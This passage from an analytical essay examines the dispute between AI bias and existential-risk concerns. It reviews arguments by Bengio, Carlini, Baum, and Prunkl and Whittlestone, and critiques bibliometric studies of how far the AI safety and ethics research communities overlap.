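Concern for one risk also need not displace concern for the other, and Hoes and Gilardi's experiments support this part of the defence fairly well for individual opinions. AISafety.info, a site that answers common questions about AI risk, makes the same case in *Isn't the real concern with AI that it's biased?*. The answer calls bias a real problem and quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who asked whether people should ignore future sea level rise because climate change is already causing droughts. It adds that some research,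 such as interpretability (the study of what goes on inside AI models), helps with both problems.

Bengio's analogy is a good reply to anyone who would ignore the future risk entirely, but it is less useful for deciding how to divide a budget. Droughts and rising seas share a cause, greenhouse gases, so cutting emissions reduces both. Some remedies for bias address only the present harm. Collecting more photos of Black people, for example, would improve a photo app without making a superintelligent machine any safer. Researchers also have limited time, and the AISafety.info answer says openly that the site's writers have chosen to spend theirs on existential risk.

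Carlini puts unfair parole decisions and human extinction on one spectrum and describes many of the harms between them. He thought that models barely better than those of March 2025 could run phishing attacks on a huge scale, researching and writing a convincing message for each victim. Slightly better ones would make mass surveillance cheap, and considerably better ones could cause mass unemployment. He placed home-made biological weapons and machines that eliminate humanity in pursuit of an objective much further along the spectrum. He asked people who fear "Doom" to talk to the public about risks it is willing to hear about, and everyone else to consider that doom was mostly their existing worries taken one step further.

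Carlini's spectrum is easier for a reader to follow than a jump from a résumé tool to the end of the world. But he orders the harms by how capable the machine has to be, not by what goes wrong with it. A model that cheats pensioners out of their savings is doing what the criminal using it wants, and a government's surveillance software is doing what the government wants, so neither is a specification failure. Readers could worry about every harm on the spectrum and still not know what alignment is.

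A simpler part of the defence is that readers need a case they can check. Nobody can inspect a superintelligent machine, but journalists could examine COMPAS scores even though the formula was secret. This favours real incidents over hypothetical paper clip factories, and well-documented incidents over famous but murky ones like Tay. Even a thoroughly documented case of bias, though, leaves readers to take the further premises about power-seeking and concealment on trust.

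### Questions hidden in "near-term" and "long-term"

Academics began proposing ways to reconcile the two sides soon after Crawford's essay. That October, Seth Baum, who had interviewed Amodei about Google Photos, quoted Crawford's "distraction" charge and took it as a sign of how poorly AI researchers had received the talk of superintelligence (Baum 2016). In *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2018) called the sides "presentists" and "futurists" and argued that the more important division was between people who develop AI for intellectual reasons and people who care about its effects on society. He thought presentists and futurists in the second group could work together on changing the norms of AI research, on safer designs and on policy.

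Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, likewise called the perceived disconnect a mistake and argued that researchers on each side have good reasons to take the other seriously. *Bridging the gap* borrows a legal idea, the "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people support the same measure without agreeing on why. For instance, someone worried about unfair sentencing and someone worried about extinction might both vote for compulsory audits.

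Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, went further and questioned the two labels. They found that writers used "near-term" and "long-term" for several things at once, sometimes within a single definition. One researcher had defined near-term issues by when they arise and long-term issues by how advanced the AI is. Prunkl and Whittlestone separated four questions:

- Capabilities: is the concern about today's AI systems or about much more advanced ones?
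- Impacts: is it about immediate effects on society or about effects much further in the future?
- Certainty: is it about problems that people understand fairly well or about speculative ones?
- Extremity: is it about effects of every size or mainly about very large ones?

Each of these is a matter of degree, and the answer to one doesn't determine the others. A biased hiring program is current technology, but if many employers use it for decades, the people it rejects may earn less all their lives and have less to leave their children. Prunkl and Whittlestone ask how far the injustices of today's algorithms might have lasting and irreversible consequences for inequality. Most of the popular books in effect call bias a near-term issue, which assumes it won't have such consequences. Both researchers said they mostly studied the later effects of fairly near technology, because others had neglected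 those effects.

Prunkl and Whittlestone also show how the labels make people talk past each other. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni disputed Bostrom's warnings by citing a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on it arriving soon. According to Prunkl and Whittlestone, Etzioni and Bostrom disagreed about how important and feasible it was to work on the problem now, and more evidence about when superhuman AI would arrive would not have settled that disagreement.

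These four questions would have made much of the dispute clearer, but a fifth matters most for the teaching examples, namely whether Amazon's tool and a runaway machine go wrong for the same reason. The two differ on all four counts, but they could still share a cause or have nothing in common. A writer has to argue for a shared cause one mechanism at a time.

### Two research communities that have not merged

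Christian saw two research communities colliding in 2016, but Roytburg and Miller found little overlap between safety and ethics research published between 2020 and 2025. They used lists of keywords and then a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 papers at twelve conferences on machine learning, language processing, and AI ethics and safety. They classed papers that matched only safety keywords as pure safety (44.6%), those that matched only ethics keywords as pure ethics (45.9%), and the rest as mixed (9.5%).

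Their main result is that 83.1% of collaborations stay within one community. They also report that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations are with other safety researchers, and 68.2% of ethics researchers' are with other ethics researchers. These figures are consistent, since the last two imply about 36 collaborations between the communities and 77 within ethics for every 100 within safety, which puts 177 of 213, or 83.1%, within one community. If people had chosen co-authors without regard to field, only about half of collaborations would have been within one community.

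However, Roytburg and Miller describe the 36 collaborations between communities as being between authors who work exclusively on safety and authors who work exclusively on ethics, which their own definitions rule out. They define a pure safety author as one who has written only pure safety papers and a pure ethics author as one who has written only pure ethics papers, so two such people could never have shared a paper. The 36 collaborations must involve mixed authors whom the study counted on one side or the other. Among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 51.0% were mixed. Writing a paper together also gives both authors the same keywords, which may make collaborators look more alike than they are.

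The distance between the safety and ethics communities is real but moderate. Roytburg and Miller traced chains of co-authors, in which each step links two people who have written a paper together. Chains of at most five steps connected 16.9% of pairs of one safety author and one ethics author, compared with 21.5% when the researchers shuffled the labels at random. They also warn that communication depends on very few people, because the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest chains between the communities. But the figure was 52.9% with shuffled labels, so most of this concentration is a feature of the whole network rather than of the divide.

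So the communities had not merged by 2025, although about half of the people who published repeatedly had used the vocabulary of both. The study leaves out journals, preprints and company reports. It also doesn't compare its results with earlier years, so it can't show whether the gap was closing, let alone whether popular books had any part in it. Researchers may also read each other's work for years without writing a paper together.

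Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh instead asked what safety researchers study. They searched two databases in November 2023 and followed up references from eleven influential papers. This gave them 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, which they sorted into eight types of risk. The largest group was about noisy data and outliers, followed by inadequate monitoring and then misspecification, which they define broadly enough to include badly chosen settings and slow retraining. The smallest group, undesirable behaviour, contained the few papers that discuss existential risk directly.

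The review concludes that safety research is much broader than the concern with extinction, and continues a long tradition of making aircraft, medicines and other technology safe. It probably exaggerates this somewhat. Its search terms included "robust", which would bring in many papers about noise, and it left out the online forums where much of the discussion of catastrophic risk takes place. It also did not search for "fair" or "bias", so it is not evidence that safety researchers had taken up discrimination. Still, much of the published work in the field is about keeping a classifier accurate when its data are poor, which readers would not expect from a headline about extinction or the story of Tay.
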